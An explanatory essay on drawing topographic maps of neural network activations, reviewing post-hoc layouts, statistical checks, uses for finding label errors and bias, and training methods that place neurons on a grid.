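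Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes serious distortion, and that the resulting plots do more harm than good when used to explore biological data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that this conclusion depends on unsuitable measures. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances, but find that the plots still contain useful information about neighbourhoods and classes.

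The reply seems mostly right for neuron maps, because their main purpose is to show which neurons are similar, not exactly how similar they are. But it is a defence of cell plots made with t-SNE and UMAP, and a topographic map also goes through a spacing step that removes the gaps between groups. The evidence from biology doesn't show how many neighbours remain neighbours after this step.

Biologists are also developing tools to find the unreliable parts of a plot. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a method that flags these parts and helps users choose better settings for t-SNE and UMAP. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes software that displays the distortion. A neuron map could similarly mark every neuron that has lost most of its true neighbours.

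### Testing a map against chance

Even a faithful map can be misleading, because the same averages usually determine both where neurons are placed and how they are coloured. If neurons are placed together because their averages for the digit 3 are similar, they should be expected to form a region on the map for 3. Krug also warns that a map can look good without containing useful information about the activations.

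The following checks cover most of these problems:

1. **Shuffle the positions.** Keep each neuron's profile but give the neurons random positions with the same spacing. Interpolation will still produce patches of colour, and the patches on the real map should be clearly larger.
2. **Shuffle the groups.** Assign the inputs to random groups of the same sizes, and repeat the whole procedure with the same colour scale. If the real groups differ more than those in all of 99 random groupings, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100.
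3. **Repeat the layout.** Run it with different random starts and compare each neuron's neighbours. In a layer of 128 neurons, two unrelated layouts would share fewer than one of a neuron's ten nearest neighbours on average, so sharing five or six is a good sign. Comparing neighbours also avoids a problem with comparing positions, which change when the whole map rotates.
4. **Use new inputs.** Compute the layout from one half of the inputs and the colours from the other half. Regions that disappear were probably noise. A harder test is to compute the layout from nine digits and colour it for the tenth, because the procedure no longer guarantees that neighbours will have similar colours.
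5. **Look up the original similarities.** Before concluding that two neurons belong together, check how similar their profiles are. This is especially important at the border between two regions, where spacing may have pushed unrelated neurons together.

A map that passes all five shows a real and repeatable pattern in the activations. It may still show nothing about how the neurons affect the output, since Lange and colleagues found little agreement between grouping neurons by what drives them and grouping them by what they affect. To test for an effect, one has to switch off a region and check whether the output changes more than it does when the same number of random neurons are switched off.

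### Comparing layers and networks

The top left of one layer's map doesn't correspond to the top left of another's, because the maps show different neurons and the layout method doesn't give them a common orientation. The colours usually have different scales as well. The readability scores aren't comparable either, because they depend on the number of neurons. In VGG16, for instance, Krug and colleagues found lower scores in the layer with 512 channels than in the one with 128.

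Krug therefore recommends comparing groups within a layer first, then comparing those relations between layers. For example, one can check whether the maps for 4 and 9 are more alike in an early layer or a late one. This works without knowing which neurons correspond.

Krug also tried rotating one layer's map until it matched another's as closely as possible across all the groups. This makes the two easier to compare by eye, but it assumes that information passes between neurons with similar activations. A very active neuron may have almost no influence on a neuron in the next layer if the weight between them is small. Some rotation will also always fit best, even if the layers have nothing in common. One could check whether the match reflects a real similarity by shuffling the groups in one layer and seeing whether the best match gets worse.

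*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* matches individual neurons across two separate networks. It runs the same inputs through both networks and calculates the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. It keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match, and calls the matched neurons Rosetta Neurons.

Suppose three neurons in network A and three in network B have these correlations:

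| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A1 and B1 are each other's best match, so they form a pair. A2 also correlates most strongly with B1, but B1 correlates more strongly with A1, so A2 remains unmatched. A3 and B3 form a pair even though their correlation is only 0.25. Requiring a minimum correlation as well would make sense for a map.

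The method found very few matches between untrained networks, and the number of matches didn't increase systematically with network size. In trained language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion, the number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many neurons would give only three to five times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match would fall to between a third and a half of what it was.

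Matching lets us draw two networks on a shared layout, with each matched neuron of network B in the same position as its partner in network A. A difference in colour at that position then means that two otherwise similar neurons respond differently to a group. Neurons without a partner need a separate map, because leaving them out would make the networks look more alike than they are.

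## Using maps to find faults and follow training

Krug and colleagues have used topographic maps to look for mislabelled data, for bias in an image classifier and for changes during training. Each use involves comparing maps of different groups of inputs. A plain table of similarities between the groups would be quicker to make and wouldn't need a layout, so the maps should show something the table can't.

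### Wrong labels in the test data

Krug and colleagues first used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They changed the label of 90 per cent of the T-shirts in the test data to "trouser" but left the training data unchanged. For each label, they separated the test pictures that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. They then drew a map for each of the resulting 20 groups, using up to 200 pictures per group.

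The network had learned from correct labels, so it still recognised most of the mislabelled T-shirts as T-shirts. These counted as mistakes under the new labels, so the group of wrongly classified "trousers" consisted mostly of T-shirts, and its map looked like the one for correctly classified T-shirts.

A mere difference between a label's wrong group and its correct group is weaker evidence. The maps for bags also differed, although nobody had changed their labels. Krug and colleagues interpret such a difference as a mismatch between the training and test data. But the pictures a network gets wrong are often unusual for their class, so some difference is likely even when the data is good.

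The high error rate makes the fault much easier to see, as Krug acknowledges. Fashion-MNIST has 1,000 test pictures per class, so 900 T-shirts had the wrong label. Suppose the network recognised all of them as T-shirts and also misclassified 50 real trousers. T-shirts would then make up 95 per cent of the wrong group. If only 1 per cent of the T-shirts had the wrong label, they would make up 10 of the 60 pictures in that group, or 17 per cent, and the map would mostly reflect the real trousers.

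A confusion matrix, which counts the network's predictions for each label, would have revealed the problem without any maps, because it would show hundreds of pictures labelled as trousers but classified as T-shirts. It can't show whether the labels or the predictions are wrong. A map of the last hidden layer may not show this either, because any picture that the network classifies as a T-shirt will probably activate that layer much as a T-shirt does. An early layer gives better evidence, because its activations depend more on what is in the picture. In this case, looking at a few of the pictures would show which is wrong.

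### Wrong labels in the training data

For the second test, Krug and colleagues relabelled 90 per cent of the zeros in the MNIST training data as ones and trained a digit classifier on the result. They did not change the test labels. This time, the maps for correctly and wrongly classified zeros looked alike.

The likely reason is that the hidden layer still responded to zeros as a distinct shape, but the network had learned to label most of them 1. Krug drew a separate map for each combination of true and predicted digit to find out which label had replaced 0. The map for zeros classified as 1 closely resembled the one for correctly classified zeros.

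Sneakers and ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST showed the same sign, although their labels were correct. They look so similar that they activate much the same neurons, and small differences decide which label the network chooses. To tell this apart from a labelling error, one has to look at the other class as well:

| Fault | Correct and wrong groups for one label | Comparison with other classes |
|---|---|---|
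| Wrong test labels | Different | The wrong group resembles the class it really belongs to |
| Wrong training labels | Similar | Usually no other class looks similar |
| Two classes confused | Similar | The other class looks similar too |

If the network confuses two classes, Krug suggests merging them or using a larger network.

Again, a confusion matrix would show that the network classified many zeros as 1, which is suspicious for two digits that look so different. The similarities between groups help to explain the mistake, but you don't need a map to see them. The published figure includes a *dendrogram*, a tree diagram that joins the most similar groups first, and this is easier to use than comparing 190 pairs of maps (from 20 maps) by eye. Krug and colleagues also knew which labels they had changed, so their tests don't show how easily someone else would find the errors.

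### Faces grouped by race, gender and age

Krug and colleagues compared how VGG16, a network whose layers developers often reuse in other systems, responded to labelled and random groups of face photographs. The photographs came from FairFace, a collection labelled by race, gender and age. Each group contained 500 photographs, according to Krug's dissertation. The maps covered layer 6, which has 128 channels, and layer 18, which has 512.

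In layer 6, each race label had its own pattern. In layer 18, the maps for Black and Indian faces were very similar, and so were those for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Latino Hispanic faces. The Middle Eastern and White groups had no clear pattern there. For age, layer 6 showed clusters for ages 0–2, 10–49 and over 50, while the maps in layer 18 changed more gradually with age.

The maps for women and men were almost exact opposites, as they would be for any two groups. The strength of the colours is more informative. In layer 6, the colours were hardly stronger than those for random groups, but in layer 18 they were clearly stronger.

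The maps suggest that VGG16 responds differently to the groups, and Krug and colleagues conclude that its deeper layers have a racial bias. But the maps don't show whether the cause is the faces themselves or something else that differs between the groups' photographs, such as lighting or background.

The difference may also be small, because averaging 500 photographs can reveal even a slight one. Suppose a channel's activation differs between two groups by a fifth of its standard deviation. The random error in this difference would be only about 0.06 standard deviations, so the difference would stand out clearly. Yet guesses of a person's group from that channel alone would be right only about 54 per cent of the time. Many channels together could predict the group better, and one could measure how much better by training a simple classifier on the whole layer.

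A system built on a layer can treat two groups the same even if the layer separates them perfectly. Suppose two channels have average activations of (4, 1) for one group and (2, 1) for the other. The maps are the same whichever channel the system uses, but scoring people by the first channel gives the groups average scores of 4 and 2, while scoring them by the second gives both groups an average of 1.

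Conversely, similar maps don't rule out bias. Suppose a channel's activation is 2 for everyone in one group, while in the other group it is 0 for half the people and 4 for the rest. Both groups average 2, but a system that accepts anyone above 3 would accept half of the second group and nobody from the first.

Krug and colleagues also emphasise that a system built on VGG16 won't necessarily be biased, and suggest using the maps to decide which biases to test for. The test should compare the system's decisions and errors across groups, including combinations such as race and gender, which the maps treated separately.

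A similarity table would compare the groups more reliably, and it would only need to cover 21 pairs of race labels. Two descriptions of layer 6 show how much the reading of a map depends on the viewer. The original paper on topographic maps found the East Asian, Southeast Asian and White groups similar, and reported that the Latino Hispanic map could be mistaken for a random one. The later study found a specific pattern for every group. Different samples or layouts may explain the disagreement, but it is hard to tell without numbers.

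The maps also give some idea of how many channels contribute to a difference and whether the same channels distinguish other groups. Using maps becomes impractical with many groups. For 62 speech sounds, Krug used tables and clustering instead, partly because many of the maps would have been almost indistinguishable. In the fifth layer of a speech recogniser, several clusters matched families of sounds such as nasals and plosives.

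Cluster scores can also mislead. In that layer, the groups for letters scored higher than those for speech sounds on a standard measure of cluster quality. But the only letter that clearly stood apart was *j*, the rarest, and Krug suspects that its separation alone produced the high score.

### White regions

In both the clothing and the face studies, part of the map was white for every group. The spacing step leaves no large gaps, so these regions contain neurons whose average activation hardly differs between groups.

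Krug and colleagues suggest that the clothing classifier may be larger than necessary, or that some of its ReLU neurons have stopped responding to any input. Krug considers the first explanation unlikely, because the network classified only 84.8 per cent of its training pictures correctly. In VGG16, the white channels may respond to things that don't appear in photographs of faces.

Krug also suggests that neurons with values of zero on every map are candidates for removal. However, such a neuron is safe to delete without further changes only if it outputs 0 for every input. If it always outputs another constant, such as 4, one first has to add its contribution to the next layer's biases. If it varies within the groups, like the earlier neuron that responded to dark backgrounds, it may carry important information.

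The lowest and highest activations over individual inputs distinguish these cases. But a neuron that is inactive for faces may still be needed for other pictures.

Neurons with values of zero appear as a white region on the map, but a similarity table between groups can't reveal them because they add nothing to the similarities. Counting the neurons with nearly flat profiles would also reveal them.

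### Watching a network learn

To follow training, Krug and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on MNIST for one *epoch* (one pass through the training data) and saved the network after each of the 1,875 batches of 32 images. They computed a layout for the final network and used it to draw all the saved versions.

The maps changed most during the first 100 batches. Regions began to appear after about 20 batches, when the network had seen 640 images, and became more detailed by about batch 120. The maps changed little after about batch 500, roughly a quarter of the way through training. Those for the digits 1 and 4 had mostly settled by then, while those for 0 and 6 were still losing some active regions. Krug and colleagues suggest that digits whose maps settle early are easier to learn.

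Using the final layout makes the maps comparable, but clear regions are most likely to appear in the final maps because the layout groups neurons that behave alike at the end of training. Neurons that behaved alike only at the start may be scattered.

Here are four invented neurons and their activity for the digit 0, where + means above average and − means below:

| Stage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
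|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | + | − | + | − |
| Final | + | + | − | − |

The neurons form two equally distinct groups early in training and at the end, but neurons 2 and 3 swap groups. A layout based on the final network puts the neurons in the order 1 2 3 4, which makes the early activity look disordered. A layout based on the early network would use the order 1 3 2 4, and training would then seem to destroy the regions.

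The early maps therefore can't show whether the network had no groups of similar neurons yet or had different groups. Drawing the same training run on a layout from early in training would help to tell which. The evidence that little changes after batch 500 is stronger, because the neurons' positions are fixed, so any large change in their average activations would change the colours.

In another experiment, Krug grouped the digits by the predicted label and the network's confidence in it. The colours were generally stronger when the network was more confident. This is partly expected because the network calculates its confidence from the same hidden activations. For example, if two digits have output scores of 1 and 0 and the other digits have negligible probabilities, the network is 73 per cent confident in the first. Doubling the hidden activations would roughly double the scores, and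 scores of 2 and 0 give 88 per cent.

Clear regions mostly appeared in groups where the network was both confident and accurate. Groups where it was overconfident had scattered patterns, but nearly all of these were low-confidence groups. Krug notes that at least one such group contained few examples, so some of the scatter may be noise.

A simpler way to find out when each digit settles would be to plot a line showing how similar its profile after each batch is to its final profile. This would cover all 1,875 saved networks, whereas Krug had to pick a few by hand. The maps are more useful for seeing which neurons change. With either method, saving every state soon becomes impractical as networks grow. The saved digit classifiers took up about 2.4 gigabytes, and a network with a billion parameters, about 10,000 times as many, would need about 24 terabytes for the same number of states.

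### Changing layouts and several layers

Krug recognises that neurons can change their roles during training, and considers letting the layout change too. Computing a new layout for every state wouldn't work, because the maps wouldn't line up. Krug instead proposes starting each layout from the previous one and adjusting it slightly. It is difficult to make the adjustments large enough to keep up with changes in the network but small enough for viewers to follow neurons from one map to the next.

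Alternatively, a single layout could be based on several stages of training. With ten digits and five stages, each neuron would have a list of 50 numbers, and neurons would be neighbours only if they behaved alike at every stage. Neurons that changed roles together would form their own region. However, the regions at any one stage would probably be less tidy than in a layout made for that stage.

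Showing several layers together is even harder. Placing their maps side by side ignores the weights between layers, and so does rotating one map to match the next. Two layers of 128 neurons each have 16,384 connections between them, and in a convolutional network each connection between channels is a block of weights. Krug expects similarity and connections to conflict in a layout based on both, as similarity and spacing did in the particle swarm.

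Krug also suggests adjusting each activation by its influence on the next layer. This would be easier to draw, and it would address the more basic problem that activation maps don't show how much a neuron's activity matters.

### Why a strongly active region may not matter

Suppose three neurons have activations of 9, 9 and 1, and their weights to an output are 2, −2 and 5. The output's score is 18 − 18 + 5 = 5. The first two neurons would form a bright region on the map, but setting them both to zero leaves the score at 5. Setting the faint third neuron to zero reduces the score to 0.

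The standard way to measure importance is *ablation*, which means silencing neurons and checking how the network's performance changes. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared activity and ablation on the same layout. They used UMAP to place 17,280 neurons from all the hidden layers of a clothing classifier, based on their responses to 9,984 test pictures. They then coloured the neurons in three ways:

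- by activation for a single picture, such as a pair of trousers
- by *class selectivity*, which is the difference between a neuron's average activation for its preferred class and for the other classes, divided by their sum
- by how specifically silencing the neuron, or its whole filter in a convolutional layer, affected accuracy on one class

The three patterns differed. The neurons most selective for a class weren't necessarily the most active for it, and neither property was enough to identify the important ones. Silencing some neurons improved accuracy on one class. One reason for the mismatch is that selectivity doesn't measure how strongly a neuron responds. Average activations of 6 and 2 give the same selectivity, 0.5, as averages of 0.06 and 0.02.

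This is some of the most direct evidence that an activity map doesn't show how important each neuron is, and the shared layout makes the mismatch easy to see. But Meyes and colleagues judged the patterns by eye, and compared activity for one picture with ablation effects over a whole class. Correlating activity with ablation effect across neurons would have measured the mismatch more precisely.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measured the relation between selectivity and importance in classifiers of small photographs. It found a correlation of −0.43, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this, and later layers showed no relation. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that redundancy between neurons can make such results hard to interpret. When researchers silenced several neurons together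 instead of one at a time, selectivity appeared beneficial.

Redundancy can hide importance. Suppose three neurons each add 5 to an output that needs a score above 4 to win. Silencing any one of them leaves 10, so none seems to matter, but silencing all three leaves 0. Silencing a single neuron can also exaggerate its importance. In the earlier example, silencing only the first neuron changes the score from 5 to −13, which makes it look essential, although it and its neighbour together contribute nothing.

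Another approach is to discourage selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos did this and found that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that it can even impair them. Nordfors's silencing experiments suggest that selective neurons can still matter in a network that has already learned to use them.

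To test whether a region on a map matters, one should therefore silence the whole region, not just single neurons. Setting the activations to zero may remove too much, because the map shows only differences from the average. If a neuron averages 10 over all digits and 12 for the digit 3, its value on the map for 3 is 2, but setting its activation to zero removes all 12. Setting its activation to its overall average of 10 removes only the difference shown on the map.

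## Training convolutional networks with neurons placed on a grid

One can fix the neurons' positions before training, rather than compute them afterwards, and train the network so that neighbours become similar. The training objective combines the usual task error with a *spatial loss* that depends on the neurons' positions. Swapping two neurons still leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the spatial loss, so the objective is lower for some orders than for others.

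### Topographic filter maps

In *Learning Invariant Features through Topographic Filter Maps*, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues (2009) trained a single layer of 400 filters with fixed places on a 20 by 20 grid that wrapped around at the edges. They trained the filters without labels to reconstruct 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs using as little activity as possible.

The usual way to limit activity is to add up the sizes of all the activations and penalise the total. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues instead divided the grid into overlapping neighbourhoods of 6 by 6 filters and charged each neighbourhood

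√(*w*₁*z*₁² + *w*₂*z*₂² + …)

where each *z* is a filter's activation and each *w* is a fixed weight that is largest at the centre of the neighbourhood. If all the weights are 1, two filters with activations of 3 and 4 cost √(9 + 16) = 5 when they share a neighbourhood, but 3 + 4 = 7 when they are in separate ones. Training therefore favours putting filters that are active for the same patches close together. Each neighbourhood starts two places after the previous one, so every filter belongs to nine of them, and the filters change gradually across the grid.

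The result was a smooth map of edge detectors, in which neighbours had similar orientations, positions and sizes. Extreme settings spoiled the map, but otherwise the exact values made little difference. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used the map mainly to get a description of images that stays stable under small shifts. When a shift lowers one filter's activation, it tends to raise a similar neighbour's, so the combined value for the neighbourhood hardly changes.

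### A speech recogniser on a grid

In their 2019 paper, Krug and Stober adapted the idea to a deep speech recognition network to draw its activations like an EEG head map. They arranged its layers of 256 filters in 16 by 16 grids and its layers of 2,048 filters in 64 by 32 grids. Their spatial loss compares the filters' weights, whereas the 2009 penalty works on activations.

For each filter, the loss computes the cosine similarity with every other filter in the 3 by 3 neighbourhood around it. It weights each similarity by 1 divided by the distance to the centre, and scales these weights to add up to 1. The four nearest filters are at distance 1 and the four diagonal ones at distance √2, so they get weights of about 0.146 and 0.104. The loss adds up the weighted similarities over all neighbourhoods.

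Krug and Stober write that training minimises this cosine similarity, which can't be right if neighbours are meant to be alike. A filter identical to its eight neighbours would have a weighted similarity of 1, the highest possible value, so minimising the similarity would make neighbours as different as possible. They probably meant cosine distance, which would fit their use of the letter *d* for the quantity. The published maps weren't smooth, so the results don't show what the software did.

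Krug and Stober coloured each filter by its profile value for a speech sound, averaged over time. The colours differed sharply from one filter to the next, so they replaced each value with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. This made the maps easier to look at, but it isn't evidence that neighbouring filters respond alike. Two adjacent blocks share six of their nine values, so adjacent averages would correlate at 0.67 on a grid of random numbers. Applying the same smoothing to a shuffled grid would show how much of the pattern came from training.

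They then found the region that responded most strongly to each sound and computed artificial inputs that excited its filters as much as possible, one at a time and together. None of these inputs showed a pattern typical of the sound. Krug and Stober concluded that the responses were still spread over too many regions. The sound T, for example, strongly activated many parts of the grid, so any one region held only a fraction of what the network had learned about it. A loss that compares only immediate neighbours does not prevent this, because similar filters in distant regions do not increase it.

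They suggested that future work compare activations instead of weights and add a penalty that covers the whole grid. Later research has tried both.

### Tying similarity to distance

Researchers who model the visual cortex developed a spatial loss that covers pairs of neurons at every distance. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) describes an early version for AlexNet, in which each neuron in the first fully connected layer has a random position on a plane. The loss is based on recordings in macaque monkeys, which show that the correlation between two neurons in the visual cortex falls as the distance between them grows.

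A simple version by Poli, Dupoux and Riad (2023) takes the average, over all pairs of neurons, of

(*S* − 1/(*d* + 1))²

where *S* is the cosine similarity between the two neurons' activations over a batch of inputs, and *d* is the distance between them on the grid. The target similarity is 0.5 for neurons one step apart, 0.33 for two steps and 0.09 for ten.

Suppose three neurons are on a line, one step apart. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and C has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The table shows each pair's contribution to the loss:

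| Order | A and B | A and C | B and C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 | (0.1 − 0.33)² = 0.05 | (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16 | 0.12 |
| A C B | (0.9 − 0.33)² = 0.32 | (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16 | (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16 | 0.21 |

The loss is lower when A and B are neighbours, as intended, but it isn't zero in either order. Training can reduce it further only by making A and B less similar and C more similar to both, so the loss changes what the neurons do as well as where they are.

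*A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (Margalit, Lee et al., 2024) applies a loss of this kind to every convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Each unit is a single position within a channel and has a place on a sheet that represents a patch of cortex. Units that respond to the same part of the image start out close together, so the layout keeps the order of positions in the image and adds an order for the channels. The training objective is the task loss plus 0.25 times the spatial loss of each layer.

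In an early layer, neurons' preferred edge orientation changed smoothly across the sheet. On a measure of this smoothness, the networks scored 0.64 to 0.83, compared with 0.68 for macaques and 0.28 to 0.39 for the same networks trained without the spatial loss. A later layer had patches selective for categories such as faces and places, similar in number and size to those in people.

The spatial loss that produced these maps lowered the typical accuracy at recognising objects from 48.5 to 43.9 per cent. In the early layer, 20 to 31 per cent of units were sharply tuned to one orientation, compared with 35 to 50 per cent without the spatial loss. Margalit and colleagues were trying to explain how the brain is organised, and the drop in accuracy may be justified for that purpose, but it is large if the aim is only a readable picture.

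*Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* reports that convolutional networks with neurons placed on a grid reproduce the division between animate and inanimate objects found in one brain region, but not the arrangement by action found in another.

To check whether a spatial loss has worked, one can plot the correlation between pairs of neurons against the distance between them. *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (2021) did this for three networks. Correlation didn't depend on distance in an ordinary network, but it followed the intended curve in a network trained with the monkey-based loss. It followed a similar curve in a third network, which wasn't trained to match one. The same plot would be a useful test of a layout computed after training.

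### Similar weights or similar activations

In an ordinary convolutional layer, all the units in a channel share the same weights, so a spatial loss can't give them different features in different parts of the image. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) gives each unit its own weights and uses a spatial loss to make the weights of neighbours similar. Training has to balance this similarity against the variety of features the task requires.

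Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, compared weights and activations as the target of the spatial loss. They used small convolutional classifiers for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They applied the loss only to a fully connected layer near the output, whose 121 neurons were arranged in an 11 by 11 grid.

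One version of the loss was the average Euclidean distance between the incoming weights of adjacent neurons, including diagonal ones. The other was 1 minus the correlation between their activations. Truong and Hasson trained ten networks at each of six strengths for each version. They also trained ten ordinary networks for comparison.

| | Ordinary training | Similar weights | Similar activations |
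|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 78% | 74–77% | 77–78% |
| Drop in MNIST accuracy after adding noise to the output weights | Larger than with similar weights | 5–10% | 10–20% |
| Are neighbouring activations alike? | No more than by chance | Yes | Less than by chance |

The last row is the most surprising, because the loss that compares activations failed to produce smooth maps. Strongly and weakly active neurons alternated in something like stripes. Neurons with similar responses were about as far apart as if they had been placed at random, whereas the loss on weights brought them closer together.

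Truong and Hasson explain that training met the activation target by making some pairs of neurons almost identical and leaving the rest unchanged. At the strongest setting on MNIST, about 21 per cent of pairs had a correlation near 1, compared with 12 per cent for the loss on weights.

This is a poor solution even as measured by the loss. Suppose the neurons form two groups, with a correlation of 1 within each group and 0 between them. If the groups occupy alternate columns, a neuron away from the edges matches only two of its eight neighbours, so its average correlation with them is 0.25. If each group occupies one half of the grid, most neurons match all eight. This smooth arrangement would have a much lower loss, so training had probably got stuck.

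Comparing activations did produce distinct regions when Truong and Hasson used Poli and colleagues' loss, which covers all distances. This suggests that Krug and Stober's second proposal, a penalty over the whole grid, matters more than their first. Comparing activations only between neighbours may even make a map worse.

The evidence on robustness is less convincing. Truong and Hasson tested it by adding random numbers to the weights between the grid and the output. But a network can reduce the Euclidean distance between its neurons' incoming weights by making all of them smaller, and in a ReLU layer, larger outgoing weights can make up for this. Halving the activations in this way halves both the spatial loss and the effect of any fixed amount of noise in the outgoing weights. Part of the advantage could therefore come from this rescaling, unless the noise was in proportion to the weights.

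Noise in the images is a better test because rescaling doesn't help with it. The loss on weights did better than the loss on activations at most noise levels on MNIST, but only with strong noise on CIFAR-10. It matched or beat ordinary training mainly at its strongest setting, which also reduced accuracy on clean images the most.

The two losses also changed what the neurons responded to. On MNIST, comparing weights produced more neurons that preferred the edges of the image, while comparing activations produced more that preferred the centre. A map of either network would therefore partly show the effects of the spatial loss.

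### Charging for the length of connections

Similar neurons may lie close together in the brain because they exchange signals and long connections take more material and energy. Researchers can build a preference for short connections into an artificial network. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022) found in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* that limits on the length and sign of connections can lead neurons to form clusters for different kinds of visual object. The clusters were highly specialised but not completely separate.

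Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, used the same principle to make networks easier to understand. Their method, *brain-inspired modular training*, places each layer's neurons along a line and stacks the lines above one another. Every connection then has a length, and the method adds to the training objective

*λ* × the sum of (length × size of the weight) over all connections

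where *λ* sets how much wiring matters compared with the task. There is a similar charge for biases. A connection's length is its sideways distance, multiplied by a constant, plus the distance between layers. If the constant is zero, all connections between two layers cost the same per unit of weight, and the charge only encourages the network to use fewer of them. If it is larger, the network also has a reason to keep its connections short.

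Here, two neurons end up near each other because they connect to the same places, even if they respond to different things. Liu and colleagues draw the connections as lines instead of colouring the neurons by activity, so their pictures show how several layers work together, which is hard to show with activation maps.

Krug expected similarity and connections to conflict when a layout is based on both. Margalit and colleagues found some overlap between the two, because their loss on similarity also shortened the wiring between layers. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes such a loss as a stand-in for wiring cost.

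### Why gradient descent rarely moves a neuron

Networks learn by *gradient descent*, which changes all the weights in small steps that each reduce the loss. This makes it difficult for a neuron to "move" to a better place on the grid, because positions are fixed and the neuron already there would have to take over its weights.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with one of each on the left and one on the right. The left hidden neuron connects the right input to the right output, and the right hidden neuron connects the left input to the left output. Each of the four connections has a weight of 2 and crosses from one side to the other. If the two sides are one unit apart and adjacent layers are too, each connection has a length of 2. Swapping the hidden neurons would reduce every length to 1.

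To make the exchange gradually, gradient descent would have to reduce the old weights while increasing the new ones. Halfway there, each hidden neuron has weights of 1 to both inputs and both outputs. Here is what happens when the left input is 1 and the right input is 0:

| Stage | Left output | Right output | Wiring cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Halfway | 2 | 2 | 12 |
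| After the exchange | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The wiring cost falls steadily, but halfway through, the two hidden neurons are identical and the network can't distinguish the inputs. Unless the wiring cost is weighted more heavily than the task loss, the total loss rises before it falls, so gradient descent doesn't take this path.

An unused neuron in the right place doesn't solve the problem. If all its weights are zero, changing only its incoming weights or only its outgoing weights has no effect on the output. Either change adds to the wiring cost, so no small first step reduces the loss.

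Liu and colleagues therefore swap all the incoming and outgoing weights of two neurons in the same layer in a single step. The network's output stays the same because of permutation symmetry. In the example, the wiring cost falls from 16 to 8 without passing through the bad halfway stage.

Trying every possible order would take too long, so the method tests swaps for only some neurons. In the experiments, it pauses every 200 training steps and ranks each layer's neurons by the total size of their weights. It then takes a set number from the top of the ranking, between 6 and 30 in most of the experiments. For each of these neurons, it finds the swap within the layer that would give the shortest wiring, and makes the swap only if the wiring would be shorter than it is now.

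Losses based on similarity have the same problem. Krug and Stober assumed that their constraint would mainly affect the order of the filters and so hardly interfere with performance, but gradient descent can't easily reorder filters that have already specialised. It can change the filters themselves more easily. According to Truong and Hasson, Margalit and colleagues avoided this by starting from a post-hoc layout, in which they arranged the units of an already trained network by similarity, and keeping those positions fixed during the main training.

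### What short wiring revealed

Liu and colleagues tested their method on small problems whose structure they mostly knew in advance. One network had four inputs and two outputs, and each output depended on a different pair of inputs. After training, the connections formed two separate parts, one for each output. Another network had to calculate *x*₁², *x*₁² + *x*₂² and *x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃². One of its layers had only three active neurons, and these corresponded to the three squares.

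A third network learned addition on a clock with 59 numbers. Its connections formed three branches, which Liu and colleagues compare to voters in a majority decision. Removing one branch reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent, depending on the branch. The network therefore needed all three, which doesn't fit a majority vote very well. If each voter were usually right on its own, the remaining two would still agree on most answers. Each branch may instead provide a different part of the evidence, which the output adds up.

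For handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues arranged the neurons in three dimensions so that the pixels could keep their rows and columns. The network removed its connections to pixels near the edge, which are always blank. The outputs for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other, probably because the digits look similar. Accuracy fell only from 98.5 to 98 per cent.

Liu and colleagues describe the general loss of performance as modest or non-existent. That is true of the classification tasks, but the prediction error became roughly 8 times as large for one of the three formulas and 11 times as large for another, though it was still small in absolute terms. All the experiments ran on an ordinary laptop processor within two hours, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for larger networks.

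The pictures also depend on the network's random initialisation. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the initial weights of the clock network noticeably changed its connections near the output, though the main branches mostly stayed in place. Different random initialisations produced more varied trees.

### Training a map or computing one afterwards

Topographic training best suits someone who already plans to train a network and can accept some loss of accuracy. The grid has no gaps to fill with misleading colours. If training doesn't swap neurons, their positions also stay fixed, so maps from different stages line up without anyone choosing a stage to base the layout on.

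Training on a grid is much less suitable for examining a network already in use. Retraining produces a different network with different neurons, so a study of how VGG16 responds to faces, for example, has to use VGG16 itself. A map of the retrained network may also not reveal faults in the original. If most of the zeros in the training data have the wrong label, a network retrained on the same data will probably learn the same mistake, but it may not have a fault that depends on the particular weights one training run produced.

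Retraining may not be possible, because it requires the training data and enough computing power, whereas a post-hoc layout needs only the finished network and some inputs. Additional training from the existing weights would take less computing power, but a spatial loss strong enough to organise the neurons would still change them.

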